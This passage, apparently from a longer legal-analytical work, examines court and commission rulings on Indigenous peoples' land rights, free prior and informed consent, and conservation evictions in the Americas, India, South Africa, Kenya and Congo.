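In March 2008 Suriname asked the Court to explain the judgment. Nearly all of its questions were about how it could restrict the Saramaka's rights, as the Saramaka's lawyers pointed out in their reply, *Response of the Victims' Representatives to the State of Suriname's Request* (Forest Peoples Programme, 2010). For example, it asked how much damage an assessment could predict before a concession became unlawful. The lawyers complained that Suriname was reading "survival as a tribal people" to mean only that a project must not endanger anyone's life.

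In *Caso del Pueblo Saramaka vs. Surinam* (2008), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights explained that survival means "much more than physical survival". It means the Saramaka's ability to preserve their special relationship with their territory, so that they can go on living their traditional way of life with their own social structure, economy, beliefs and customs. Under the narrower reading, which the Court rejected, a company could clear the whole forest, move everyone into housing with a clinic and a food allowance, and still comply with the fifth condition.

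The definition is broad, but the judges did not say how much damage is too much. They told Suriname that the acceptable level of impact may differ from case to case, and that the main criterion is whether the people can still survive as a people. A way of life usually declines gradually, as game becomes scarcer and young people leave. Experts could easily disagree about which concession pushed the damage past that limit, and a court may not be able to tell until after it has happened.

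Suriname also asked whom it should consult and who should receive the benefits. It feared that Saramaka living near a concession would confront the company if they got nothing, and it proposed to design the sharing system itself. This concern was reasonable, since the clans hold separate lands within a common territory and a mine may harm only one of them. But a government that chooses the recipients can favor the people most likely to agree with it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights refused to let Suriname design the system unilaterally. The Saramaka choose their own representatives for each consultation and settle disputes about the benefits under their own customs.

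### Bauxite, oil and national parks

Suriname lost a similar case eight years later. The Kaliña and Lokono are Indigenous peoples of the lower Marowijne River, where the state had created three nature reserves on land they claimed. Companies mined bauxite, the ore of aluminium, in one of these reserves, Wane Kreek, from 1997. In *Case of the Kaliña and Lokono Peoples v. Suriname* (2015), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Suriname had provided none of the three safeguards before the mining began. The concession dated from 1958, before Suriname joined the American Convention, but this did not excuse the state because the mining started after it joined.

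The Court could judge how Suriname ran the reserves but not how it had created them, because that too happened before Suriname joined the Convention. It held that conservation and Indigenous rights are compatible in principle, and that the peoples must be able to take part in managing a reserve, keep access to their traditional land and its resources, and share in the benefits of conservation, so far as this is consistent with protecting the area. A stricter rule is difficult to defend on environmental grounds, since Suriname had allowed an open-pit mine inside the Wane Kreek reserve.

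The U'wa of Colombia waited much longer for a ruling, taking their case to the Inter-American system in 1997 and winning in 2024. Colombia had permitted oil and gas projects and granted mining licences on their ancestral territory. EarthRights, which represented the U'wa, reports that the Court found Colombia responsible for allowing extractive projects there without consultation, and for failing to clarify colonial land titles or to mark out and title the U'wa's reserves. The Court also held that the projects had violated the U'wa's right to a dignified life, and that Colombia had wrongly excluded them from managing El Cocuy National Natural Park, an area sacred to them where the state had promoted tourism.

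### Does the test license extraction?

Critics can fairly say that these rules give a government a lawful way to mine Indigenous land. The Court said that the right to property does not rule out concessions, and then listed what a state must do before granting one. Suriname read the judgment this way in 2008, when it suggested that it could license outsiders once it had met the three requirements. A ministry can consult the people, commission an impact assessment, offer them a share of the benefits and then proceed with a project that most of them oppose, provided that the project isn't large enough to require their consent.

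The safeguards apply in addition to the other conditions. A project that would destroy the people's relationship with their territory is unlawful even if the ministry has consulted them. A large project with a major impact requires their consent. In 2008 the Court repeated that any restriction must meet strict requirements, and said that only specific and exceptional circumstances could justify one. This is a substantial change from the 1982 decree, under which inclusion in a development plan was enough.

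The reply describes the rules correctly but is less convincing about how the Court applied them in Saramaka. After setting out necessity and proportionality, the judges considered participation, assessment and benefits, and found that Suriname had failed on each. They never asked whether the country needed this timber or could have cut timber elsewhere. They did not need to, because the concessions were already unlawful, but their summary of when a state may grant concessions includes only the safeguards and the limit on damage. A government that reads only the summary could easily overlook the requirement to show a public need. In Sawhoyamaxa, the Court had refused to let Paraguay rely on output alone, but a state that treats the safeguards as a checklist could bring back the productive-use argument without having to defend it.

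The remedies were also mild. The Saramaka's lawyers had asked for the market value of the timber. The Court awarded $75,000 for material damage, on equitable grounds, and $600,000 for the harm to the Saramaka's culture and spiritual life, or about $22 a person in total. It left the existing concessions in place and told Suriname to review them and decide whether it had to change the holders' rights to ensure the Saramaka's survival. A company that had obtained its licence without any of the safeguards could therefore keep it if the damage did not threaten that survival.

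## Niyamgiri and Sarayaku: whether consent means a right to refuse

In the Saramaka case, the Inter-American Court required a people's consent for large projects with a major impact. For smaller projects, and for peoples outside that court's jurisdiction, whether consent is required largely depends on how one reads the duty in UNDRIP's Articles 19 and 32 to consult "in order to obtain" FPIC. Neither article covers what happens if the people refuses. If it has only a right to be heard, a government can consult it and still give the land to a more productive user.

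### Three readings of FPIC

Many governments read FPIC as a duty to seek agreement. On this view, a state may go ahead over the people's objection if it has consulted in good faith and changed its plans where it reasonably could. The United States took this position when it endorsed UNDRIP in 2010. The case for it is that an elected government answers to everyone, that the minerals often belong to the state, and that a few thousand people should not be able to deny a whole country its oil or bauxite.

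James Anaya, the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples from 2008 to 2014, argued that the need for consent depends on the harm. He told the Human Rights Council in 2009 that Article 19 gives no general veto. But he said that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against proceeding without consent, and that in some cases the presumption becomes a prohibition. By 2013 he treated consent as the general rule for mining and drilling inside Indigenous territory, with narrow exceptions. The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Council, took a similar position in its 2018 study of FPIC. Its members accepted that peoples may withhold consent, and tied the state's duty to obtain it to the scale and lasting effects of a project.

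Many Indigenous organisations go further and derive a right to refuse from self-determination. They argue that if a people may freely choose its own economic development, a ministry cannot decide for it that its hill should become a mine. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, half of whose members are Indigenous nominees, declared in 2011 that consultation can never replace FPIC.

The drafting history of UNDRIP supports the governments' position. The UN working group's 1993 draft provided that states "shall obtain" consent before adopting measures that affect Indigenous peoples, and it gave those peoples a right to require consent before any project on their land. Negotiators replaced both passages with a softer duty to consult in order to obtain consent. They kept strict wording in Article 10 on relocation and Article 29 on storing hazardous materials, which suggests that they softened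 the other passages deliberately.

Even so, the governments' reading leaves parts of the text unexplained. A state that consults a people after signing the contract can hardly be doing so in order to obtain consent. Article 28 entitles a people to redress for land taken, used or damaged without its FPIC, even if it was consulted first. Anaya's reading explains these provisions better, but Articles 19 and 32 contain no threshold of harm. He drew the threshold from the rights to property, culture and self-determination that a project would affect, so his reading is an interpretation of human rights law as a whole. It shares a practical weakness with the Saramaka rule, because somebody must estimate the harm before it happens.

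The word "veto" makes the disagreement look wider than it is. A homeowner who refuses to sell to a railway company leaves the company with no right to the house, but the state may still take it by compulsory purchase. An Indigenous people's right to refuse could work the same way if the state could override it only under Article 46, which sets a strict test of necessity. That version differs from Anaya's mainly over small projects. It differs much more from the governments' reading, under which a state that has consulted needs no special justification for going ahead.

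### Explosives in the forest

About 1,200 Kichwa people live at Sarayaku in the Ecuadorian Amazon, two or three days by river from the nearest city. In 1992 Ecuador gave them and their neighbours title to their land. Four years later Ecuador's state oil company signed an exploration contract with a consortium that included the Argentine firm CGC. The contract covered 200,000 hectares, and Sarayaku owned 65 per cent of the area. Ecuador did not consult the people of Sarayaku.

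In *Case of the Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights described how the oil company CGC tried to get Sarayaku's consent. The company sent in a medical team whose patients had to sign a list before treatment, and the list later served as a letter asking for the oil work to continue. It also paid individuals to recruit others. In May 2000 it offered $60,000 for development and 500 jobs, which Sarayaku's assembly turned down the next month in front of the company's representative. CGC then hired a firm of sociologists and anthropologists. According to people in Sarayaku, the firm set out to divide the communities and discredit their leaders, and created a "Community of Independents of Sarayaku" to sign an agreement.

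The crews came in anyway in late 2002, protected by Ecuador's army. The people of Sarayaku closed their school, stopped ordinary work for four to six months and set up six camps along their boundary, where food ran out. By the time CGC suspended the survey in February 2003, the company had loaded 467 holes with about 1,433 kilograms of pentolite, an explosive. It had also felled trees and destroyed water sources and at least one sacred site. When the Court ruled nine years later, Ecuador had removed less than 20 kilograms of the explosive.

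The Court held that Ecuador had a duty to consult from May 1999 at the latest, after it had ratified Convention 169, even though the oil contract was older. Its requirements for a valid consultation were much the same as in Saramaka, including early talks held through the people's own institutions and an independent impact assessment. It also held that the state, not the people, had to prove that these requirements had been met.

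Ecuador had argued that CGC's dealings with the villages counted as consultation. The judges replied that a state cannot delegate the duty to consult, least of all to the company that wants the oil. They also held that good faith rules out corrupting leaders, setting up rival ones or bargaining with individuals without the community's knowledge, which covers most of what CGC had done.

Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, describes the ruling as upholding FPIC and the standards for applying it. The Court linked FPIC to a people's cultural identity, but it ordered Ecuador only to consult Sarayaku properly before any future project. Ecuador had admitted that it never consulted, so the judges did not need to decide what happens when a people takes part in a proper consultation and still refuses. Sarayaku's assembly had refused a company's offer, outside any state consultation,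 and the state carried on regardless.

### Twelve assemblies vote against a mine

The Dongria Kondh, who live in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha in eastern India, did get to answer the state. They hold the hills sacred as the home of their god Niyam Raja. The state-owned Orissa Mining Corporation and a subsidiary of the mining group Vedanta wanted to mine bauxite on the hilltop for Vedanta's refinery below. The companies needed clearance to use about 661 hectares of forest, according to Odisha TV's *Gram Sabha to decide bauxite mining in Niyamgiri within 3-months*. The national environment ministry refused in August 2010. It had found that the mine would extensively violate forest and environmental law and the rights of the communities in the hills, according to Amnesty International's *India* (2013).

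The mining corporation challenged the refusal, and India's Supreme Court ruled in April 2013 in *Orissa Mining Corporation Ltd vs Ministry Of Environment & Forest*. The judges relied on the Forest Rights Act of 2006, which recognises forest dwellers' claims to land they have long used. An unsigned briefing note, *Supreme Court Judgment on Vedanta Case* (2013), describes how the judges read the Act together with the constitution's guarantees for tribal peoples and for religious freedom. The court sent the outstanding claims, including religious ones, to the gram sabhas, assemblies of all the adults in a village. It did not give the villagers ownership of the bauxite or a general power over mining.

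The gram sabhas had three months to decide. The Court ordered that a judicial officer be present and that neither the companies nor any government influence them. Odisha's government selected twelve of the more than one hundred villages in the hills, and campaigners condemned this as far too few. All twelve voted against the mine in July and August 2013, and the ministry refused clearance again the following January. In 2016 the Supreme Court declined to let the mining corporation reopen the votes.

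Down To Earth reported at the time that the Court had left the last decision to the environment ministry, though accounts of the case often credit the villagers with the final say. The refusal held partly because the ministry had already rejected the mine and had spent years defending that decision in court. It also helped that the votes were unanimous, which left the company no friendly faction to sign with, and that judicial officers had observed them. A ministry that favoured the mine could have tried to override the same votes, although it would then have faced claims under the Forest Rights Act and the constitution.

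Vedanta is still trying to mine Niyamgiri. In September 2026 its head, Anil Agarwal, met Odisha's chief minister and called for Niyamgiri to be reopened "immediately". He promised jobs for the tribal population and said that new gram sabhas across the hills had given unanimous approval. Lada Sikaka, who leads the villagers' campaign, called this "a blatant lie", according to *Niyamgiri*, in the National Herald, a newspaper linked to the opposition Congress party. Police arrested Sikaka in mid-October. Tribal representatives quoted in Business Standard's *Tribals vow to oppose renewed mining push in Odisha's Niyamgiri hills* (2026) said their position had not changed since 2013. Sahoo (2026), in *Orissa HC Rejects Vedanta Plea On 150 MT Bauxite Supply Agreement*, reported that the state's High Court would not revive Vedanta's terminated bauxite supply agreements. At the end of October the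 mine was still blocked.

The campaign to reopen Niyamgiri shows a weakness in any right to refuse. Because a mine cannot be undone, villagers have to win every vote to keep it out. Anaya argued in 2013 that states should not press peoples into further consultations about a project they have clearly opposed. UNDRIP contains no such rule, and a permanent bar on new consultations would go too far, since a new generation might want the mine.

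### "Not even paper consent"

India's land acquisition act of 2013 requires the state to obtain the gram sabha's prior consent before acquiring land in a Scheduled Area, a district with special constitutional protection for its tribal population. Negotiators took this kind of wording out of UNDRIP. The Supreme Court enforced the consent requirement on 18 November 2026, in a case from another part of Odisha.

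Dalmia Cement held a mining lease in Odisha but did not own all of the surface land, so it asked the state to compulsorily acquire farmland in three villages. Justice Satish Chandra Sharma's judgment in *Bibol Toppo vs State Of Odisha* (2026) describes what followed. The village bodies unanimously rejected the proposal in January 2020, but officials carried on. The public hearing on the project's social impact was never held because of Covid-19. Villagers filed objections in October 2021, and the district's chief official rejected all of them four days later. Odisha's High Court upheld the acquisition in 2024.

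The Supreme Court quashed the land acquisition. According to The New Indian Express' *SC quashes Odisha's 2021 land acquisition for Dalmia Cement mining project*, the judges found that the High Court had reduced a mandatory requirement to "a paper formality", and that in this case there was "not even paper consent". They also objected that Dalmia's adviser on land acquisition had sat on the expert group reviewing the social impact assessment.

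Because the land was for a private company, the state also needed the prior consent of at least 80 per cent of the affected families. Odisha claimed to have 482 such consents, but the Court found no evidence that officials had obtained them properly or at the proper stage. According to Down To Earth's *‘Not even paper consent’*, the Court also rejected Dalmia's argument that a gram sabha could not override landowners who agreed. The company had a point, since an owner who wants the compensation loses the chance to take it if the neighbours vote against the mine. But the neighbours have to live beside the mine, and a company that needs only individual signatures can collect them one family at a time.

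The mining lease did not help Dalmia either. A lawyer explains in Business Standard's *Dalmia Cement case* that the lease governs relations between the company and the state, and gives the company no rights against the surface owners. So where the state owns the minerals, a people with no claim to the ore can still keep miners off its land. But the protection comes from a statute, which Parliament can amend, and the Court left Odisha free to start again if it obtains genuine consent.

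### How consent is manufactured

There are many cases like Dalmia's. India's state auditor flagged 136 land acquisition cases in Odisha's tribal areas in 2024, and according to the news site Article 14, officials had bypassed the law in each one. The auditor did not draw a random sample, so the figure does not show how common the practice is, but 136 cases are hard to attribute to a few careless officials.

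In other cases, the paperwork is in order but the consent may be false. In 2025, a parliamentary committee heard about gram sabhas (village assemblies) that supposedly approved bauxite mining in ten villages on 8 December 2023. Hindustan Times' *Parl panel flag violations in land acquisition* quotes an unnamed participant who said that all ten had met at the same hour and that the same officials had signed as present at each. Villagers also alleged that signatures were forged. However, the National Herald reports that a district magistrate told the High Court he had attended the disputed meetings and vouched for them, though he would need to explain how he reached them all if they met at the same hour.

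Vedanta is also developing a bauxite deposit at Sijimali, in the same two districts as Niyamgiri. The first physical step there was an access road through the forest, and about 70 people, most of them police, were injured in a clash over it in April 2026. According to Rout's *Hill in conflict* (2026), villagers say the police raided them at night and opened fire, while the police say they used only tear gas, against people armed with axes and swords. State officials had argued that the road was public infrastructure and not part of the mine, according to Hindustan Times' *Vedanta gets key clearance for Sijimali mine access road in Odisha*. The road received its own forest clearance in May, subject to two pending legal challenges. Splitting a project this way makes it harder for villagers to refuse the mine later, because the company has already built part of what it needs by the time they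 have a say.

Judicial officers supervised the twelve village votes at Niyamgiri in 2013, and every village refused. Executive officials ran the recent meetings and recorded unanimous approvals that villagers disown. The comparison is rough because years had passed and many of the villages were different, but it suggests that who runs the meeting may matter as much as what the law requires of it.

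### Consulting people after the decision

Governments and companies that skip consultation often offer to hold it later. South Africa's Constitutional Court rejected such an offer in 2026. The case concerned consultation, not consent, so it did not establish a right to refuse, but it is relevant to the "prior" in FPIC.

In 2014 the government granted Impact Africa the right to explore for oil and gas off the Wild Coast, where people fish and hold ceremonies by the sea. Shell bought half of the right in 2021. Impact advertised its plans in English and Afrikaans, although most people there speak isiXhosa, and in newspapers that the communities did not get. Traditional leaders told its consultants to speak to the wider community, but the consultants took no steps to do so. An appeal court agreed that the right was unlawful but kept it in force while the companies consulted people as part of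 a third renewal.

The Constitutional Court set the licence aside. Mail & Guardian quotes Justice Jody Kollapen's reasoning that consulting the communities now would not vindicate their right to be consulted at the outset or repair the injury to their dignity. A practical reason was that the environmental plan dated from 2013, and both the science and the proposed operations had changed since. The holding most useful for other cases was that the appeal court had given too much weight to the 1.1 billion rand that the companies said they had spent. If such spending could save an unlawful licence, companies would have an incentive to spend early. The judges also would not assume that new jobs were a benefit without asking who would get them and what the communities would lose. Shell and Impact may apply again.

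### Peoples who cannot be asked, and peoples who want to mine

The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in voluntary isolation in and around Ecuador's Yasuní National Park. Outsiders have killed some of them, and an infection that is mild elsewhere could wipe them out. A state cannot consult them about an oil well without doing them grave harm. In 2013 the Inter-American Commission argued that a people's choice to remain isolated should count as a lack of consent to projects on its land. In September 2024 the Inter-American Court found Ecuador responsible for failing to protect the two peoples. It required the state to apply the precautionary principle, which means preventing serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty about where the people are or how a project would affect them.

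This protects a people that never speaks to the authorities, but somebody still has to show that the people exists, and governments may prefer not to look. In a 2007 newspaper article, Peru's president Alan García made the productive-use argument, complaining of idle land and untapped resources, and suggested that environmentalists had invented the "uncontacted" native of the jungle to oppose oil.

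The opposite difficulty arises in Brazil, where many of the Cinta Larga want to mine. Their territory contains diamonds, and illegal digging has brought violence for decades. Brazil's 1988 constitution allows mining on Indigenous land only with Congress's authorisation and after the affected communities have been heard, but Congress never passed the law needed to implement this. In August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that lets Cinta Larga communities explore for minerals in four territories under temporary safeguards until Congress passes that law, according to The Northern Miner's *Brazil’s top court breaks Indigenous mining deadlock* (2026).

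A people must be able to agree as well as refuse if it is to control its land, though environmentalists may regret the ruling. If it could only refuse, it would hold the forest on outsiders' terms, much as the Xákmok Kásek had to under the Chaco nature reserve. By the same reasoning, Sarayaku's neighbours were free to sign agreements with CGC, as some did. Their consent could not bind Sarayaku, though it left the community more isolated when the crews arrived. Agreement within a people is harder to judge. Mining income tends to go to those who control the mines, while everyone who drinks from the rivers is exposed to the pollution. FPIC leaves the people's own institutions to decide whose agreement is enough.

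## Endorois and Ogiek v. Kenya: evictions for conservation

Kenya removed the Endorois from a lake and the Ogiek from a forest on the grounds that it was protecting wildlife and the forest that feeds rivers. Conservation is harder for a court to dismiss than logging as a reason for a people to give up its land. A logging concession mainly benefits a company and a treasury, whereas a forest that feeds rivers benefits everyone downstream, and a wildlife reserve protects animals that have no other defence. Kenya was still making a version of the productive-use argument, because it told the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that a reserve lets wildlife yield "optimum returns" to the nation in culture, beauty, science and money.

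Conservation also raises the factual question of whether residents have to leave, which mining usually doesn't. A village cannot stay on the site of an open-pit mine, but herders may well be able to share a lake shore with antelope, in which case the government can have its reserve without evicting anyone.

### Lake Bogoria

The Endorois, a community of about 60,000 herders, grazed their cattle around Lake Bogoria in Kenya's Rift Valley during the rains and moved to the Monchongoi forest in the dry season. The shore had good pasture and salt licks that kept the animals healthy. The Endorois believe that the spirits of their dead live on in the lake, and they held circumcisions and yearly festivals beside it. After independence in 1963, county councils held the land in trust for the people living there.

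In November 1973 the government declared the area a game reserve and told the Endorois to leave. According to their complaint, wildlife officials promised 400 families plots of fertile land, and promised the community a quarter of the tourist revenue and 85 per cent of the jobs. In 1986, 170 families received 3,150 shillings each, about £30. Kenya did not deny that its officials regarded the money as relocation assistance rather than payment for the land. In 1994 President Daniel arap Moi, who was also the Endorois' member of parliament, met them at his hotel by the lake. He ordered the local authority to keep the promises, and had to repeat the order a year later.

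Most of the Endorois ended up on semi-arid land at the edge of the reserve, and elders commonly reported losing more than half their cattle. They sued, and in 2002 Kenya's High Court dismissed the case. The court called the lake a national natural resource and said people could not benefit from it just because "they happen to be born close" to it. That year the government also licensed a private company to mine rubies on other land the Endorois claimed.

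### Public need and lawful means

In *Centre for Minority Rights Development (Kenya) and Minority Rights Group International* (2009), the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found for the Endorois on every article they had invoked. On property, it applied Article 14 of the African Charter, which allowed Kenya to encroach on the right only for public need or the general interest of the community, and only in accordance with appropriate laws.

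The Commission set a higher threshold of public need for Indigenous land than for individual private property, because losing the land can endanger a people's food, culture and survival. It also required any limitation to be proportionate, which includes using the least restrictive measure that would achieve the aim. The Commission never quite accepted that the reserve served a legitimate aim. Even if it did, the Commission reasoned, Kenya could have achieved that aim by other means, since the Endorois had been willing to work with the government on a reserve that respected their property. Kenya had instead taken away all their legal rights in the land, and the Commission held that a limitation cannot be proportionate if it makes a right illusory.

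Kenya replied that it had reduced the community's property right but left its access intact, and that herders could sometimes graze cattle in national reserves. By then the Endorois no longer had to pay the reserve's entrance fee. But the reserve's managers could withdraw the access, the grazing and the fee waiver at will. The Commission held that international law requires ownership, because a people that has only access can be evicted again.

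Kenya also failed the test of legality. The wildlife statute used to create the reserve banned hunting there but did not authorise anyone to remove residents. To end the trust, the authorities had to formally set the land apart and publish a notice, and the Commission held that declaring a reserve was not enough. The constitution also required prompt and full compensation, and the Commission thought that £30 for an ancestral home went against "common sense and fairness".

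The Commission then applied the three Saramaka safeguards to a nature reserve, and found no effective participation, no reasonable share of the benefits and no prior impact assessment. The Endorois negotiators could not read the documents officials gave them, and nobody made clear that the loss would be permanent. Many families stayed until 1986 because they thought the reserve and their herds could coexist. The Commission said Kenya must obtain the Endorois' FPIC for any project with a major impact on their territory. Elsewhere, it seems to require consent for every encroachment on Indigenous land.

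The decision is also imprecise elsewhere. The Commission wrote that forced evictions "by their very definition" cannot be in accordance with the law, which would make the rest of the test unnecessary. But it also cited with approval a UN committee's view that the most exceptional circumstances can justify them. The decision therefore leaves the exact limits of a government's powers unclear, although Kenya had clearly exceeded them.

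### Culture, rubies and development

Article 17 of the Charter protects a people's culture and, unlike Article 14, contains no clause allowing restrictions. The Commission inferred that the Charter's drafters expected few limits, if any. Here too it assumed for argument's sake that the reserve was a legitimate aim, but found that Kenya had failed to secure the Endorois a right of access for festivals and rituals, which did no harm to the ecosystem. Kenya had also threatened their way of life as herders by cutting them off from the salt licks.

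The Endorois had no traditional attachment to rubies, which raised the same problem as gold had in Saramaka. Kenya said that the prospecting lay outside the reserve and that two of the three licensed companies belonged to the local community. The complainants said that the prospecting had poisoned their only remaining water source. Article 21 of the African Charter provides a broader right than the American Convention, because it entitles all peoples to dispose freely of their wealth and natural resources. The Commission found a violation, but it borrowed much of its reasoning from Saramaka and concluded that the Endorois may dispose of their resources "in consultation with" the state. It recommended that Kenya pay them royalties from existing economic activities but did not say whether they owned the rubies.

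Article 22 guarantees a right to development. The Commission held that development must widen people's choices and that people must take part in shaping it, so a government that fails to meet either requirement violates the right. Giving food aid to people it has evicted is not enough. Kenya pointed out that reserve revenue had paid for schools, clinics, wells and roads. The Commission accepted that the money had financed useful projects but found too little evidence that the Endorois had benefited from them.

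Kenya argued that the Endorois had a democratic say because they voted for the county councils, which decided these matters in full session. It also argued that communities ought to contribute to society at large and "not only to care selfishly" for themselves. The Commission answered that the consultation had been inadequate, and noted the complaint that officials had refused to register the Endorois' own representative body. It did not discuss majority rule itself, but by Kenya's own account the Endorois were one of four clans in the area, so the other clans could outvote them on what happened to Endorois land.

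### Which people owns the wildlife?

The Charter gives several of these rights to "peoples", a word that its drafters deliberately left undefined. Kenya denied that the Endorois were a distinct people, since they share a language and names with the other Tugen clans. The Commission listed features that a people may have, such as ethnic identity, linguistic unity and a common economic life, but did not check the Endorois against each one. It relied on their shared history and religion, their tie to the lake and their own view of themselves. Within a few paragraphs it called them a tribal group, an indigenous community and a people.

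Critics have long complained that the Commission uses the word "people" inconsistently. In 2001 it treated the Ogoni, who live in one oil-producing part of Nigeria, as a people with a right to the resources of their region. Two years later, in a case about the invasion of the Democratic Republic of Congo, it treated the whole Congolese population as the people whose resources the invaders had plundered. In May 2009 it recognised the inhabitants of Southern Cameroon as a people, although they belong to many ethnic groups.

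If "the people" in Article 21 means the whole Kenyan nation, the article supports the High Court's view that the lake belongs to everyone, but if it means the Endorois, the article supports their claim to a share of every tourist's fee. One could defend the Commission by saying that both are peoples, each with rights at its own level. That is probably the best reading of the Charter, but it requires a rule for cases where the two want different things from the lake, and the Commission has not supplied one.

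### The Mau Forest

The Ogiek are traditionally hunters and honey gatherers. About 15,000 of the roughly 20,000 Ogiek live in the greater Mau Forest, which covers about 400,000 hectares in western Kenya. Governments had been evicting them since colonial times. In October 2009 the Kenya Forestry Service gave them and other settlers thirty days to leave, on the grounds that the forest was a reserved water catchment and belonged to the state. There was a real public interest in protecting the forest, because rivers that rise in the Mau supply farms, towns and wildlife across a large part of the country.

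A task force appointed by Kenya's prime minister reported in 2009 that the Mau Forest had lost about a quarter of its area in roughly fifteen years. Much of the loss was official policy, and in 2001 alone the government removed more than 60,000 hectares from protection, mostly for settlement.

The Ogiek case went from the African Commission to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. After failing to broker a settlement, the Court gave judgment in *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* on 26 May 2017. It accepted that preserving the forest could in principle be a public interest, but found that Kenya had produced no evidence that the Ogiek were the main cause of the damage. Reports written by the government, or with its help, attributed the damage to encroachment by other groups, the state's release of land for settlement, and ill-advised logging concessions.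 Kenya conceded that the Ogiek were not responsible for all of the degradation. The Court therefore held that evicting them was neither necessary nor proportionate.

The African Court used evidence more strictly than the Commission, which had declared the Endorois herders "best equipped" to look after the lake without citing any ecological study. The Court asked only whether Kenya had shown that removing the Ogiek would save the forest, so the Ogiek did not have to prove that they were better conservationists than the state.

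The Court found violations of the rights to property, religion, culture, natural resources and development. It also found discrimination, because Kenya had recognised other groups, such as the Maasai, but refused the Ogiek the same status. It observed that Kenya could have used measures that interfered less with the Ogiek's religion, such as working with them to maintain their sacred sites. It accepted that "peoples" can include an ethnic group within a state, provided the group does not challenge the state's sovereignty or territorial integrity.

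The Ogiek lost their claim that the evictions violated the right to life. The Court read this right as protecting physical life rather than a decent existence, and it found no proof that the evictions had caused any deaths. The Inter-American Court had read the right more broadly in the Paraguayan cases, holding that squalid living conditions beside the road could themselves violate it.

### Access or title

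The 2017 judgment left Kenya room to argue that the Ogiek did not own their land. The African Court had recognised their right to occupy, use and enjoy it, but, relying on Article 26 of UNDRIP, had remarked that the rights in that article need not amount to ownership in the classical sense, with a power to sell. At the next stage Kenya argued that the Court had never found the Ogiek to be owners, that access to the forest would be adequate restitution, and that titling would obstruct nomadic groups who use the Mau seasonally. Kenya also said it remained committed to carrying out the judgment, but *Kenya ordered to redress wrongs done to Ogiek indigenous minority* reports that forest officers had evicted 300 Ogiek families in July 2020.

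In *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v Kenya (reparations)* (2022), the judges rejected these arguments. They held that "mere access to land is inadequate" (AfricanLII 2022) and ordered Kenya to mark out the Ogiek's ancestral land in consultation with them and grant collective title. *Reparations at last*, by Minority Rights Group, one of the organisations that brought the original complaint, gives the deadline as two years. Where outsiders hold leases or concessions on the land, Kenya must arrange talks on whether they can stay in return for rent or royalties. If the talks fail, Kenya must compensate the outsiders and return the land to the Ogiek.

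The Court awarded modest damages of 57.85 million shillings for material loss and 100 million for moral harm, together worth about $1.3 million, or some $67 for each Ogiek. The claim had been for $297,104,578, based on a survey of the community. ESCR-Net's *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* explains that the Court rejected the survey because it was unclear how the surveyors had priced several of the losses. The judges then set a figure in equity, guided by Inter-American awards. They had good reason to distrust the survey, but a state that pays less than half a per cent of the claim has little financial reason to avoid further evictions. The land title, if Kenya grants it, is worth far more than the damages.

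The Court also ordered Kenya to consult the Ogiek about conservation projects on their land, as well as development and investment, according to Forest Peoples Programme's *Indigenous Ogiek in Kenya celebrate reparations judgment*. A government therefore cannot avoid consultation by calling a project a reserve. But the Court decided who should hold the Mau without hearing from many people who said they had a stake in it. It rejected more than 1,400 applicants who asked to join the case as interested parties, as well as some Ogiek from a settlement scheme at Tinet.

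### The Batwa of Kahuzi-Biega

The Batwa of the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo lived by hunting and gathering in the forest that became Kahuzi-Biega National Park. The government created the park in 1970 and enlarged it in 1975, largely to protect the eastern lowland gorilla. Over that decade it expelled several thousand Batwa without consultation or compensation, and most became landless labourers and squatters on other people's farms.

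Minority Rights Group and a Congolese organisation took the Batwa's case to the African Commission in 2015, and the Commission's decision became public in 2024. The Commission rejected the premise that protecting the forest required removing people from it. It found violations of the Batwa's rights to property, religion, culture, natural resources and development, among others. It recommended that the state give them collective title, repeal the laws that keep them out of the forest, compensate them and apologise publicly.

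The Batwa case was harder than the other two. In October 2018, while the complaint was pending, groups of Batwa moved back into the park. Fergus Simpson and Sara Geenen, who studied the return, found that some Batwa leaders went into business with traders and armed groups, and that timber cutting and charcoal burning spread in the park's highlands. Investigators for Minority Rights Group reported that guards and soldiers then attacked Batwa villages, burned homes and killed residents. Supporters of the Batwa can reply that people with no title and no other income will sell what they can before someone evicts them again. That may well explain the charcoal burning, but the trees were still lost, which suggests that returning land during an armed conflict will not protect a forest without money, policing and secure title.

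### What conservationists can say

Conservationists argue that extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can compensate displaced families, even if Kenya did so badly. They also point out that a way of life may be harmless at one population density and damaging at another. The reserve at Lake Bogoria covers only about 107 square kilometres, yet the African Commission recommended unrestricted access for grazing and set no limit on the number of animals. The Commission found that rituals do not harm the ecosystem, but this finding does not cover the effect of cattle.

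Evidence from Kenya's rangelands gives this worry some support. Joseph Ogutu and colleagues reported in 2016 that wildlife there had fallen by about two thirds since 1977, while the numbers of sheep and goats had risen by about three quarters. Competition with livestock is one likely cause of the decline, along with fencing, poaching and drought. Other research found that wildlife had declined at much the same rate inside Kenya's parks as outside them, so keeping herders out did not guarantee that wildlife would be protected.

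The evidence from tropical forests is more favourable to Indigenous peoples. Jocelyne Sze and colleagues compared Indigenous lands with similar unprotected land across the tropics from 2010 to 2018. Deforestation was lower on the Indigenous lands, by about as much as in official protected areas, and in Africa the reduction was greater on Indigenous lands than in protected areas. Comparing similar land addresses the objection that Indigenous lands lose less forest because they are often remote, though it cannot rule out every hidden difference. Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi found in 2020 that deforestation on Indigenous territories in the Brazilian Amazon fell once the state had completed their collective title, but not before. Their result supports the African Court's preference for title over access, at least where the threat comes from outsiders whom a title-holder can exclude.

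Satellites measure tree cover, however, and a forest can keep its trees while hunters empty it of animals. Advocates also overstate their case when they repeat the popular claim that Indigenous territories hold 80 per cent of the world's biodiversity, which Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues showed in 2024 has no sound basis. The research supports the narrower conclusion that evicting a people is not generally necessary to keep its forest standing. That is enough to defeat most evictions under a necessity test, because the government has to show why this particular people must leave.

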